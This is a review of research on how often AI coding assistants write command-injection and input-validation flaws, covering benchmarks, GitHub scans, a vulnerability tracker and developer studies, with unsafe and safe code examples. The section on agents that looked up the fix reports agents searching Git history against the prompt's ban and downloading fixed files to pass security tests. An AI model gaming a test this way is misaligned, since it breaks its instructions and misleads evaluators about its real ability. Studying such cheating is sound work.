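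Siddiq and Santos (2022), in *SecurityEval Dataset*, gave Copilot 130 Python prompts covering 75 types of flaw. Six prompts were about CWE-20 and two about CWE-78, but the paper gives no separate results for either. Siddiq and Santos read the generated code and found the intended flaw in 96 cases (74%), while CodeQL found it in only 24. CodeQL may therefore have missed unsafe code in the 2021 study too, though probably less of it, because Pearce and colleagues had avoided flaws that CodeQL couldn't detect and had taken many scenarios from its documentation.

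### GitHub's filter

In February 2023, GitHub (2023) announced a filter that would block insecure suggestions as Copilot produced them. GitHub said that Copilot was by then generating an average of 46% of its users' code. The filter used a language model to approximate static-analysis tools. According to GitHub, it was very fast and could recognise vulnerable patterns even in incomplete code. When it found one, Copilot would offer a different suggestion.

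GitHub said that the filter targeted "the most common vulnerable coding patterns" and named three: hard-coded credentials, SQL injection and path injection, which lets input reach files outside the intended folder. It did not name command injection or missing input validation. The word "including" came before the list, so the filter may have covered other flaws, but GitHub named the same three in *Universe 2023* (2023) that November. The February announcement had no figures on how many unsafe suggestions the filter caught.

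Even a good filter of this kind might have caught few cases of missing input validation, because the static-analysis tools it imitated often fail to detect them.

### The 2023 repeat

Majdinasab and colleagues reran the 29 Python scenarios with a newer version of Copilot. In one place they report that the share of unsafe suggestions fell from 36.54% to 27.25%, and in another from 35.35% to 25.06%. Their detailed results support the 27.25% figure, with 112 unsafe suggestions out of 411. Their 36.54% for the original study seems to come from a copying error, because they list 1 of 22 suggestions as unsafe in one password scenario where Pearce and colleagues list 11 of 21. With the original counts, the share fell from 38% to 27%.

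| Python scenarios | Unsafe in 2021 | Unsafe in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ping | 15 of 23 (65%) | 10 of 22 (45%) |
| Pattern for example.com | 1 of 25 (4%) | 0 of 4 |
| Redirect to example.com | 0 of 18 | 0 of 15 |
| All 29 | 219 of 571 (38%) | 112 of 411 (27%) |

The improvement in the ping task is weak evidence that Copilot got better. If Copilot had not changed and each suggestion were an independent sample, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in four. The suggestions were not fully independent, because both teams had removed duplicates.

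The top suggestion for the ping task went from safe to unsafe, although the unsafe label is probably wrong, since the code doesn't use a shell. Across all 29 scenarios, the number of unsafe top suggestions fell from 11 to 5. The two studies defined "top" slightly differently. The 2021 study used the suggestion with the highest confidence score, but the newer Copilot didn't show scores, so Majdinasab and colleagues used the first suggestion that appeared. Both counts include only one suggestion per scenario, although Copilot's answers vary.

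Majdinasab and colleagues collected up to 55 suggestions for each scenario, but after they removed invalid code and applied their stricter test for duplicates, the address checks included only four distinct patterns for example.com. The change from 1 of 25 to 0 of 4 is therefore no evidence of improvement. They didn't repeat the share-price task because it was in C, although it had accounted for nearly all the validation failures in 2021.

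### Why the overall rate fell

Six scenarios about passwords and other credentials account for most of the fall. Three of them concerned protecting users' passwords (CWE-522). In 2021, Pearce and colleagues marked 40 of 61 suggestions for these three as unsafe, often because the code scrambled passwords with an outdated method. In 2023, Majdinasab and colleagues marked 3 of 46 as unsafe, but they write that they did not consider the strength of the method. They also say that most suggestions for one of these scenarios contained errors and that they marked those as not vulnerable.

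The other three scenarios concerned passwords written directly into the code (CWE-798), where the count fell from 23 of 65 to 0 of 47. GitHub's filter targeted this flaw, so Copilot may really have improved, but Majdinasab and colleagues also had to replace the original CodeQL queries for these scenarios.

Without those six scenarios, the unsafe share barely changed, from 35% in 2021 (156 of 445) to 34% in 2023 (109 of 318). Leaving those scenarios out may hide a real improvement in how Copilot handled credentials.

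Results for the other two flaws that GitHub had named were mixed. For path injection, the share of unsafe suggestions fell from 12 of 30 to 3 of 25, though one of the two scenarios had also needed a new CodeQL query. For SQL injection, it fell from 33 of 57 to 23 of 52. One SQL task improved from 8 of 12 to none of 16, but another worsened from 12 of 25 to 19 of 27. The unsafe share also rose, from 20 of 68 to 35 of 57, for a flaw that GitHub had not named, the unsafe loading of structured data from outside (CWE-502).

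The filter's effect is hard to isolate because GitHub introduced it together with a new Codex model and a change that let Copilot use the code after the cursor as well as before it. Any of these could have affected the suggestions, and the repeat did not test Copilot with the filter switched off.

The repeat also left out the two C tasks that had produced the worst command-injection results. Later researchers reused some of the scenarios in altered form. *Large Language Models for Code* (2023), which tested a way of making models write safer code, rewrote two command-injection scenarios from C in Python because most of its training examples of that flaw were in Python. Results for those versions can't be compared directly with Copilot's C results, in which 40 of 43 suggestions were unsafe.

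## How often do the assistants of 2025 and 2026 write these flaws?

The best separate figures for the two flaws date from early 2025. In those tests, models rarely wrote command injection flaws in Python or Go but wrote them fairly often in JavaScript and Ruby. Only two tasks tested for inadequate input validation, and the flaw appeared in 10% of the working programs for one task and 28% for the other. Coding agents have since become much better at writing secure code overall, but the main results from 2026 either combine dozens of flaws into one score or leave these two out.

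### Writing a whole server

Vero and colleagues made BaxBench's 392 tasks by combining 28 scenarios, such as a shopping cart and an image converter, with 14 frameworks (toolkits for building web servers) in six programming languages. The prompt specifies which requests the server must accept and what it must return. In the main experiment, the prompt doesn't mention security.

The researchers tested 11 models in early 2025. They collected ten programs per task from most models, but one per task from each of the three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and cost more to run. OpenAI's o1 wrote the most working programs (60%), while OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest secure-pass rate for a single attempt (35%). The attack scripts succeeded against about half of the working programs.

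That half covers 13 kinds of flaw, and command injection makes up little of it. Every working program for the logging scenario had a log-injection flaw, which can let an attacker forge log entries. In seven other scenarios, 66–99% of the working programs were open to cross-site scripting, which puts an attacker's code into web pages that other people view.

### Command injection in five applications

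Five of the scenarios included a test for command injection. The table gives the share of working programs that had the flaw, averaged over all models and frameworks.

| Application | Outside program that the prompt mentions | Open to command injection |
|---|---|---|
| Process monitor | `ps` | 37% |
| Image converter | `convert` | 10% |
| Compiler feedback | None | 0% |
| PDF joiner | `pdfunite` | 0% |
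| PDF-to-text converter | `pdftotext` | 0% |

The attacks found no command injection in the compiler scenario, although it looks the most dangerous because the server has to compile a stranger's code. One likely reason is that the server can save the code in a file and give the compiler a file name that the server chose, so no outside text enters the command. The two PDF applications can work the same way. However, 62% of the compiler programs let a visitor reach files outside the intended folder.

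The process monitor reports on programs running on the server. A quick way to find one by name is to pass the output of `ps`, which lists processes, to the search program `grep`. In JavaScript, this takes one line:

```javascript
exec("ps aux | grep " + name, (error, output) => send(output));
```

The `exec` function gives the string to a shell, as `shell=True` does in Python. A safer version runs `ps` with fixed arguments and does the searching in JavaScript:

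```javascript
execFile("ps", ["aux"], (error, output) => {
  send(output.split("\n").filter(line => line.includes(name)));
});
```

The visitor's text never reaches a command in this version, so there is nothing to quote or escape.

### Large differences between languages

Vero and colleagues also give the rates for each framework. The next table groups these rates by language and adds rates for code injection and input validation. A range shows the lowest and highest rates among a language's frameworks.

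| Language | Command injection | Code injection | Input validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go (3 frameworks) | 0% | 0% | 12–48% |
| Rust (1) | 2% | 0% | 14% |
| Python (4) | 1–5% | 9–48% | 13–26% |
| JavaScript (4) | 15–19% | 32–52% | 3–45% |
| PHP (1) | 18% | 0% | 12% |
| Ruby (1) | 27% | 67% | 0% |

The rates in the command-injection column are consistent with how easy each language makes it to avoid the shell. Go's standard function for starting a program takes the arguments separately, and Python's `subprocess.run` accepts a list. JavaScript, PHP and Ruby all have a short, familiar way to send a whole string to the shell. Easier tasks can't fully explain Python's low rates, because every framework was tested on the same five applications.

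Models wrote working code less often in the less popular frameworks, so some of these figures are based on few programs. The zeros and the high rates for Ruby and PHP are therefore less certain than the figures for Python.

The choice of model made less difference to command injection. Nine of the 11 models wrote the flaw into 3–8% of the working programs that could contain it. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 7B, had the lowest rate at 2%, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had the highest at 16%. The models that wrote the most working or most secure programs overall, o1 and o3-mini, had no clear advantage, at 7% each.

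### The calculator and `eval`

In Python, the short route through BaxBench's calculator scenario is to pass the visitor's sum to `eval`:

```python
result = str(eval(expression))
```

This line also runs any other expression that a visitor sends. Across all models and frameworks, 46% of the working calculators were open to code injection.

A safe calculator has to read the expression's structure and permit only arithmetic. A minimal version looks like this:

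```python
import ast, operator

OPS = {ast.Add: operator.add, ast.Sub: operator.sub,
       ast.Mult: operator.mul, ast.Div: operator.truediv}

def calculate(node):
    if isinstance(node, ast.Constant) and type(node.value) in (int, float):
        return node.value
    if isinstance(node, ast.BinOp) and type(node.op) in OPS:
        return OPS[type(node.op)](calculate(node.left),
                                  calculate(node.right))
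    raise ValueError("Not plain arithmetic")

result = str(calculate(ast.parse(expression, mode="eval").body))
```

`ast.parse` turns the text into a tree without running it. The function then calculates the parts of the tree it recognises and rejects everything else, including function calls. Negative numbers would need one more rule. Vero and colleagues found that secure calculators were on average 15.1% longer than exploitable ones in tokens, the units of text that a model produces. The average difference over all scenarios was 5.9%.

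Go and Rust have no built-in equivalent of `eval`, which probably explains their zeros in the table. In languages that have one, the rate of code injection varied widely by model. It was 81% for Qwen2.5 7B and 54% for Llama 3.3 70B, but 5% for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and zero for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. These figures also include a product-catalogue scenario, in which the flaw was much rarer. By early 2025, several leading models had almost stopped using `eval` on a visitor's input, although most of them still wrote some command injection.

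### Missing checks in the recipe and shopping apps

Only two BaxBench scenarios have exploit tests for inadequate input validation (CWE-20). These tests exposed the flaw in 28% of the working recipe applications, where users upload, comment on and rate recipes, and in 10% of the working shopping carts.

These figures probably understate how often models omit a check. BaxBench's functional tests include invalid requests, so a program that accepts a request it should refuse can fail as incorrect and be excluded from the CWE-20 rate. The 10% and 28% cover checks that the functional tests didn't require.

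Other missing checks appear under different labels, such as CWE-400, which covers input that makes a program use too much memory or processing time. A limit on the input can sometimes prevent this. The attacks exposed this flaw in 99% of the working programs that search files with a visitor's pattern, 83% of those that extract text from zip files and 57% of the calculators. MITRE's definition of input validation includes checking quantities, so the flaw in some of these programs could reasonably count as CWE-20 too.

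Stronger models were not reliably better at validation. The rate was 25% for o1 and 22% for o3-mini, against 9% for GPT-4o and 7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek-R1 had no cases. But each reasoning model wrote only one program per task, so its rate is based on at most 28 programs, and one or two more failures would change it noticeably.

### Seven assistants and the ping task

*Security of LLM-generated Code* appeared in 2026 but tested tools from about 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Amazon CodeWhisperer. The researchers gave seven assistants 81 Python tasks, described in ordinary language and based on the scenarios in the 2021 Copilot study. Depending on the assistant, they found at least one flaw in 73–90% of the programs.

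Of the 995 findings, only three were command injection and four were inadequate input validation. The largest group, 381 findings, was exposure of sensitive information, mostly because programs left Flask's debugging mode on.

The numbers are small partly because only three of the 81 prompts were about command injection and only five about input validation. Across the seven assistants, that makes 21 and 35 programs, respectively. Three findings in 21 programs would be about 14% if each came from a different program.

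Even that count is too low. The researchers print an answer to the ping task from IBM's watsonx that calls `os.system("ping " + url)`, which they describe as open to command injection, but their table lists no command injection for watsonx. CodeQL, which produced the counts for this flaw, may have missed the seven-line program because the code seems to contain a sink but no source, only a function with a `url` parameter. CodeWhisperer's answer to the same prompt was 43 lines long, checked the input and used `subprocess.run`.

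### Agents working on real projects

BaxBench tasks require new programs, but developers often use agents to change existing ones. SusVibes, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests such changes with 200 tasks from 108 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from a security flaw that the project's developers once fixed (Compagna, 2026, *Agent Security League*). The benchmark's creators removed the affected code and wrote a feature request for it. The agent receives the rest of the project, the request and the functional tests, and has one attempt to write the missing code.

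The creators withheld a second set of tests, which the developers had added when they fixed the flaw. They confirmed that the vulnerable code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, while the fixed code passed both. An average project contains about 163,000 lines of Python, so the agent has far more to read than in any of the earlier tests.

In the original SusVibes results, from December 2025, the agent program SWE-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4 wrote working code for 61% of the tasks, but only 10.5% of its solutions were both working and secure. The same model in another agent program, OpenHands, had the highest secure score, 12.5%.

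Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools, has continued the test with newer models under the name Agent Security League. Each score is for a model combined with a harness, the software that lets the model read files and run commands. All the results below use Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. The first four are from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* and were run from February to May 2026. The last three are from *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, September 2026). The last column shows the number of secure solutions divided by the number of working ones.

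| Model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 16.8% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

From Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.6, the agent wrote much more working code, but the secure share of that code stayed the same. That share tripled after Opus 4.6. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the score rose from 20.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 34.1% with its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Still, more than half of the working solutions from the best models failed the security tests. Endor Labs' September results do not cover the newer Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

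Scores also vary with the harness. GPT-5.5 wrote working code for 84.9% of the tasks in the code editor Cursor and 62.6% in Codex, but its secure scores were close (24.0% and 22.4%). Claude Opus 4.8 had a secure score of 20.7% in Cursor and 14.5% in Claude Code.

All of these agents had some help from the prompt, which included an instruction to follow security best practices but no mention that the code had once contained a flaw.

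### Agents that looked up the fix

Endor Labs' first scores for newer models were far too high because agents had copied the answers. The project folders still contained the Git history, including later changes such as the security fix, and agents searched it even though the prompt forbade this. In the worst run, SWE-Agent with Claude Opus 4.6, Compagna confirmed copying in 163 of the 200 tasks. Without those solutions, the secure score fell from 64% to 1.5%.

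When Endor Labs hid the history, some agents downloaded the fixed file from GitHub instead. The company now checks suspicious solutions with an automated process in which a language model makes the final decision. It gives no credit for confirmed copying.

Compagna also found 21 tasks with unreasonably strict security tests. One test for Jinja, a Python library that fills in web-page templates, required an error message containing the words "Spaces are not allowed". An agent would fail if its code rejected the dangerous input with a different message. Endor Labs dropped these tasks from the scores, leaving 179, but kept them as a check, because an agent that passes one has probably seen the original fix.

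An agent can also remember a fix from its training, without looking anything up. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) gives the secure scores with and without these remembered fixes.

| Model | Remembered fixes count | Remembered fixes don't count |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.4% | 32.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.3% | 37.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | 31.8% | 19.6% |

The correction changes which model ranks first. It may be too severe, because it counts a remembered solution as a failure even though the agent might have written secure code without the memory. The uncorrected score counts those solutions as successes, so it may be too high. Opus 5's ability on unfamiliar code could therefore lie anywhere between the two scores. GPT-6 Astra's score needs no correction, since Compagna (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, reports no confirmed copying or recall.

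Small differences in the standings mean little. Compagna puts the uncertainty of each score at two to three percentage points, and Endor Labs has revised some scores by more than that. *Claude Opus 4.7 sets new records in the Agent Security League* (Haynes, 2026) reported a secure score of 22.9% for that model in Cursor, which Endor Labs later lowered to 18.4%. Endor Labs also raised the score for GPT-5.4 in Codex from 17.3% to 21.8%. Its *Recall not reasoning* attributes the revisions to scoring errors and to forms of cheating that earlier checks had missed. Neither problem could explain a rise from 6% to 37%.

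The standings don't show how much of this progress concerns command injection or input validation, because they give only one overall score for each combination. Even a breakdown by kind of flaw would rest on a handful of programs, since the 200 tasks cover 77 kinds, an average of fewer than three tasks per kind.

SusVibes counts one task as cross-site scripting, though the flaw is also a problem with checking input. The library html-sanitizer removed dangerous code from text before converting unusual characters to their ordinary equivalents. An attacker could write `<script>` in full-width characters, a wider form common in East Asian text, and the library would leave them in place and then convert them into a working tag. Fable 5.1 was the only model to avoid the flaw. It rebuilt a method of about 300 lines and placed the conversion before the check.

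### What Veracode's 56% covers

Veracode, which sells security products, publishes one of the most quoted figures in this field. In its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), models chose a secure solution in 56% of tasks on average, compared with 55% in the first report in the series. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best among the 11 models of summer 2026, with 68%, below the 72% scored by the previous year's leader, GPT-5 Mini.

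Command injection is not among the flaws tested, and neither is inadequate input validation. The 80 tasks cover four others, each in Java, JavaScript, C# and Python. Averaged over all the models in the series, the results differ enormously between them:

| Flaw | Secure solutions |
|---|---|
| Weak encryption (CWE-327) | 87% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-80) | 15% |
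| Log injection (CWE-117) | 12% |

A test of only the first two flaws would have given an average of about 85%, and a test of only the last two about 14%. The overall figure therefore depends on which flaws Veracode chose, and it can't be used to estimate the rate for a flaw that wasn't tested. Of the flaws tested, SQL injection is the most similar to command injection, because both have a standard fix that keeps input separate from the command. Even so, assuming that models avoid command injection 83% of the time would be a guess.

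Veracode chose flaws that its own analyser could detect accurately and for which a short description leaves a clear choice between a safe and an unsafe solution. It rejected path manipulation because a model can't know which file paths are legitimate in a particular application. Most missing input validation checks are hard to include for the same reason.

Each task gives the model a single function with a gap and a comment that describes the missing code. Veracode tests whether the completed function compiles and whether the analyser finds the flaw, but not whether the function does its job. It tested the models without a harness, so a developer who uses an agent may get different results.

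### IOActive's test of 27 configurations

*The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026) reports a larger test by the security consultancy IOActive, which gave 730 prompts to 23 models and three coding applications, one of them in two versions. The prompts didn't mention security, and automated detectors rated each program as secure, partly secure or vulnerable.

The detectors rated 38 of the 54 programs in the code-injection category (70.4%) as vulnerable. These programs came from only two prompts, each answered by all 27 configurations. One prompt, apparently for the small scripting language Lua, produced 25 of the vulnerable programs and the other produced 13, so the high overall rate is mostly due to one task.

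Neither command injection nor input validation is in Flood's list of the 25 categories with the highest rates. If IOActive measured either one separately, its rate can't have been above 46.9%, the lowest rate on the list. The list does include business-logic flaws, at a rate of 72.8% across 81 programs. These flaws may include missing checks on values such as prices and quantities.

The results need some caution. In different places, Flood gives the average security score as 58.1%, 58.9% and 59.8%, and the share of Python programs that are vulnerable as anywhere from 33.7% to 60.5%. The ranking is also odd, because StarCoder2, a small open model from 2024, scored higher than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The scoring ignores whether a program works, and the detectors have less to find in simple or incomplete code.

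Two comparisons within the study are more useful because IOActive used the same detectors for both sides. GPT-5.4 scored 59.5% when IOActive called the model directly and 78.7% in the Codex application. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 55.9% when called directly and 63.4% in Claude Code. Tests of bare models may therefore underestimate the security of the code that developers get from agents.

IOActive also ran a set of prompts five times on each of 20 models, with a setting that makes the answers more varied. In 13.8% of the individual tests, the same model got a perfect score in one run and zero in another.

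### Has either flaw become rarer?

Command injection in Python has probably become less common. CodeQL marked 65% of Copilot's suggestions for the ping task as unsafe in 2021 and 45% in 2023. The seven assistants of about 2024 produced three findings in 21 programs for similar tasks, or four if the watsonx example is counted, and BaxBench found the flaw in 1–5% of the relevant Python programs in early 2025. The tasks and detection methods changed between studies, so these figures don't show how large the decline was. JavaScript and Ruby have no comparable earlier results, so it isn't clear whether their rates fell, but they were still high in BaxBench, at 15–27%. The trend is also unclear for C, where Copilot did worst in 2021, because none of these later studies reports a separate rate for command injection in that language.

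There is no good evidence that inadequate input validation has declined. In the clearest early result, the share-price task, 13 of 22 suggestions lacked a check. BaxBench's rates of 10% and 28% are lower, but they come from different applications and exclude programs that failed the functional tests.

The best agents of late 2026 probably write both flaws less often than the models of early 2025 did, but this is an inference from an overall score in the Agent Security League. It could be wrong for a particular flaw, since Veracode found that models got better at avoiding SQL injection until about late 2024 while their record on log injection stayed flat or got slightly worse.

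## Do the flaws reach real projects, and do developers catch them?

Both flaws reach real projects. Researchers have found them in public code that developers credited to an assistant, and a group at Georgia Tech has traced published vulnerabilities, including command injection, to changes that AI tools helped write. No one knows how common the flaws are in assistant-written code, because most of it isn't labeled. Developers don't reliably catch the flaws. In experiments, many didn't notice that code they had written with an assistant was insecure.

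### Files that developers credited to Copilot

Source files contain no built-in sign that an assistant wrote them. In *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, Fu, Liang and colleagues (2023) therefore looked for code that developers had said came from an assistant. They searched GitHub for phrases such as "by GitHub Copilot" and "with CodeWhisperer" in Python and JavaScript files and in project descriptions. After removing duplicates, they had 3,589 results. Two researchers checked these by hand and removed solutions to programming exercises and results that only discussed an assistant.

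The study kept 733 files, which it calls "snippets" although their median length is 74 lines. Of these, 335 have a comment crediting an assistant, and 398 come from projects whose descriptions said that an assistant had written everything. Copilot accounts for 672 of the files, and most of the code dates from 2022 and 2023.

The researchers scanned every file with CodeQL and a second analyser, Bandit for Python or ESLint for JavaScript. They flagged a file if either tool gave a warning. Two people then checked the warnings and discarded false alarms, as well as flaws in code that the assistant didn't seem to have written.

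| Language | Files | Files with a confirmed weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 419 | 124 (29.5%) |
| JavaScript | 314 | 76 (24.2%) |
| Both | 733 | 200 (27.3%) |

These 200 files contained 628 weaknesses of 43 kinds. The most common was the use of predictable random numbers, with 114 findings, which is serious when a program generates passwords but usually harmless in a game. Code injection was second, with 62 findings, and command injection was fourth, with 39 (6.2%). Those 39 findings can affect at most 39 files, so no more than about 5% of the full sample had a confirmed command injection flaw.

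The reviewers found only eight cases of inadequate input validation. This count is a poor measure of how often checks were missing, because the reviewers looked only at code that an analyser had flagged, and analysers seldom detect missing checks.

The command-injection count also depends on a labelling decision. Bandit files its warnings about programs called without a full path under CWE-78, the command-injection category, but Fu and colleagues judged CWE-427, which concerns the folders a system searches for a program, a better fit. If all 35 findings they recorded under CWE-427 came from these warnings, keeping Bandit's label would have raised command injection from 39 findings to 74 and ranked it second.

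In Fu and colleagues' sample, command injection was the second most common weakness in the Python files but wasn't among the top five in JavaScript. BaxBench, by contrast, had few cases in Python and many in JavaScript. The most likely explanation is that BaxBench set the same tasks in every language, whereas developers use the two languages for different jobs. In Fu and colleagues' sample, 39% of the Python files were utilities such as scripts and command-line tools, which often start other programs. Half of the JavaScript files belonged to web applications, and JavaScript that runs in a browser can't call a shell. Some of the Python flaws may also be less serious than the term "command injection" implies. If only the owner of a script runs it, the person supplying the input could have run the same command directly.

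Copilot Chat repaired none of the command injection flaws that Fu and colleagues gave it.

### A larger scan with a lower rate

*Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* describes a similar search from February 2024 that also covered ChatGPT and TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript. The search returned 82,413 results, most of them duplicates, documentation or other text. The researchers also required the credit to the AI tool to be in a comment, which removed 280 files where the search for "from" plus a tool's name had found an import statement. They kept 7,117 files, about nine in ten of them credited to ChatGPT.

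CodeQL reported at least one weakness with a CWE number in 861 of the 7,117 files (12.1%), with 4,241 findings of 77 types in total. The 12.1% figure is a narrower measure than the 46.4% of files with any issue, but it still includes some untidy code that is rarely dangerous, because the CWE catalogue has entries for unused variables and code that never runs.

The study doesn't give an overall count for either command injection or inadequate input validation. It ranks command injection second among the "most critical" types, with an average severity of 8.68 out of 10. The researchers calculated that average from published vulnerabilities in the US national database, so the ranking reflects how serious command injection tends to be rather than how often assistants write it. Inadequate input validation made up 12.5% of the 104 findings in ChatGPT's TypeScript code. Both flaws were among the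 five most common types in Copilot's JavaScript, but that list comes from only 40 findings in eight files.

This scan found weaknesses in 12.1% of files, while Fu and colleagues found them in 27.3%. The gap could be partly because this larger scan used one analyser instead of two and included TypeScript, where ChatGPT's rate was just 2.5%. Even for Python alone, ChatGPT's rate was 16.2%, well below the 29.5% that Fu and colleagues found.

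The two teams also identified AI-written code differently. Fu and colleagues decided by hand whether each flaw came from the assistant. In the larger scan, everything from the comment onwards counted as AI-written. The median distance from the comment to the first flaw was 43 lines, so a person could have written some of the flawed code.

### Who labels their code

These samples include a file only if a developer accepted the assistant's code, kept it, published it and mentioned the tool. Mentioning the tool is probably the least typical step. The paper on the larger scan suggests that such mentions may be more common in code from students and less experienced developers, and in projects with strict documentation habits. Most of the projects were also obscure. About 61% had no stars, the bookmarks GitHub users give to projects they like. The samples included no software that companies keep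 private.

An example with invented figures shows how much the measured flaw rate can depend on who credits the assistant. Suppose beginners and professionals each publish 1,000 assistant-written files, and 30% of the beginners' files and 10% of the professionals' contain a flaw. The true rate is 20%. If the beginners credit the assistant in 100 of their files and the professionals in only 20 of theirs, a search for credited files will find 120, about 32 of them flawed, and the researcher will report 27%. If careful developers are the ones who add credits, the search will understate the rate instead. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

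These samples also have no matching set of files that people wrote without an assistant. They show that insecure code attributed to an assistant gets published, but not that the assistant made those projects less secure.

The larger scan provides only weak evidence that fewer flaws survive in code that more people read. Projects without stars made up 61% of the total but had 50.3% of the findings, so projects with stars had more findings each on average. This may be because popular projects contain more code. Only projects with over 1,000 stars had lower rates.

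### Tracing published vulnerabilities to AI tools

Code flagged by an analyser may be harmless. A published vulnerability is stronger evidence, because somebody has found and reported a specific flaw in released software. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* starts from these reports and checks whether an AI tool wrote the faulty code. The name refers to "vibe coding", which means building software by describing it to an AI model, often without reading the resulting code.

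The tracker collects advisories, the public notices that announce vulnerabilities, and looks for the commit (a saved set of changes to a project) that fixed each one. Git records which commit last changed each line, so the tracker can identify the earlier commit that wrote the lines the fix replaced. It checks that earlier commit for traces of 40 AI tools, such as a line naming Claude as co-author or a bot's e-mail address. It then uses language models to assess, from the fix and the earlier commit, whether the earlier commit caused the vulnerability or only changed the same file.

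By 24 March 2026, the tracker had scanned 46,831 advisories going back to May 2025 and linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools, 43 of which it rated critical or high in severity. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* describes the tracker when it had 74 cases, about 18 from 2025 and 56 from the first three months of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the monthly count rose from six in January to 15 in February and 35 in March.

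Dividing 78 by 46,831 understates the share of vulnerabilities in new software that AI tools cause. Only 24% of the advisories came with a fix that Vibe Security Radar could follow, and it can't detect an AI tool that leaves no signature or whose signature the developer has removed. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, who works on the project, calls the count a lower bound and estimates that the real number is five to ten times higher.

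That estimate depends heavily on projects like OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. OpenClaw has had more than 300 advisories and appears to be largely AI-written, but Zhao's team could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 of them. Those 20 would be more than a quarter of the 74 cases, so the tracker's results are far from an even sample of software. The rise in early 2026 is also hard to interpret. Agents were writing more code by then, but more of them may have been signing it, and more people may have been looking for flaws. Comparisons between tools are also unreliable. Claude Code and Copilot account for most of the cases, but Zhao says this is partly because they leave the clearest signatures.

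### A branch name in a shell command

One of the tracker's entries, Vibe Security Radar's *CVE-2026-31862* (2026), is a textbook case of command injection. It concerns Cloud CLI, a program for controlling coding agents from a desktop or phone, whose server runs Git commands for the user. In July 2025, a commit with Claude as co-author added a feature for publishing a branch, a named line of work within a project. The central line did roughly this:

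```javascript
await execAsync(`git push --set-upstream ${remoteName} ${branch}`);
```

`execAsync` passes the finished string to a shell, and `branch` comes from the user's request. The program checked that the value matched the name of the current branch, but that doesn't make the name safe, because Git allows semicolons and some other shell characters in branch names.

The developers' fix was equivalent to this:

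```javascript
validateBranchName(branch);
validateRemoteName(remoteName);
await spawnAsync("git", ["push", "--set-upstream", remoteName, branch]);
```

This change combines the two repairs for the ping handler, an argument list and an input check. The developers changed the other Git commands in the file in a similar way.

*CVE-2026-31862*, an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, classifies the flaw as CWE-78 and rates its severity 9.1 out of 10, although an attacker would have to log in first. The flaw became public in March 2026, nearly eight months after the commit.

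It is less clear whether the AI tool "introduced" the vulnerability, a question the tracker used three models to assess. GPT-5.4 classified the commit as the cause because it added a new unsafe command. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated this unlikely because many older commands in the same file already joined user input to a shell string. The models' descriptions of the commit match, but their verdicts differ on whether adding another instance of an existing flaw counts as causing it. The tracker lists the case as confirmed, but with a confidence of only 6%.

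Other entries involve unchecked input that never reaches a shell. OpenClaw built the path of a temporary file from an identifier it received from the messaging service Feishu. It didn't check the identifier for `..` segments, which move up to a parent folder, so an attacker who controlled the value could make the program write files elsewhere. A program can avoid this by choosing the file name itself or by confirming that the final path is still inside the intended folder. PDFME, a library for producing PDF files, didn't limit how much compressed data could expand, so a small piece could make the program run out of memory, as a huge number could in the shopping-list program.

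### Experiments with developers

Public code and vulnerability databases contain only the flaws that got past developers. To study how people handle an assistant's suggestions, researchers have given them programming tasks and compared their work with and without an assistant.

The two best-known experiments are *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) and *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2023). Both tested OpenAI's Codex, the model behind the first Copilot. OpenAI later gave the same name to an unrelated coding agent. Asare and colleagues, who had tested Copilot on old flaws from real projects, also ran a user study. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) summarises these three studies and reports a new one.

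| Study | Participants | Assistant | Tasks | Effect on security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | 47 students and professionals | Codex | Five security tasks in Python, JavaScript and C | Significantly less secure code |
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58 students | Codex | A linked list in C | At most 10% more critical flaws |
| Asare and colleagues | 25 students and professionals | Copilot | Two realistic tasks in C | Better only on more complex problems |
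| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 professionals | Copilot with GPT-4o | Two tasks with Java security libraries | No significant improvement |

Perry and colleagues also found that participants with the assistant were more likely to overestimate how secure their code was. Sandoval and colleagues found that an AI assistant helped students write working code.

Other researchers have described the *Lost at C* result in different ways. Mousavi and colleagues present it as a small increase in critical flaws, Fu and colleagues take it as a sign that language models add no new security risk, and *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* describes it as better security with the assistant. The descriptions probably differ because "at most 10%" is an upper limit, which rules out a large increase but is compatible with a small increase, no change or a decrease.

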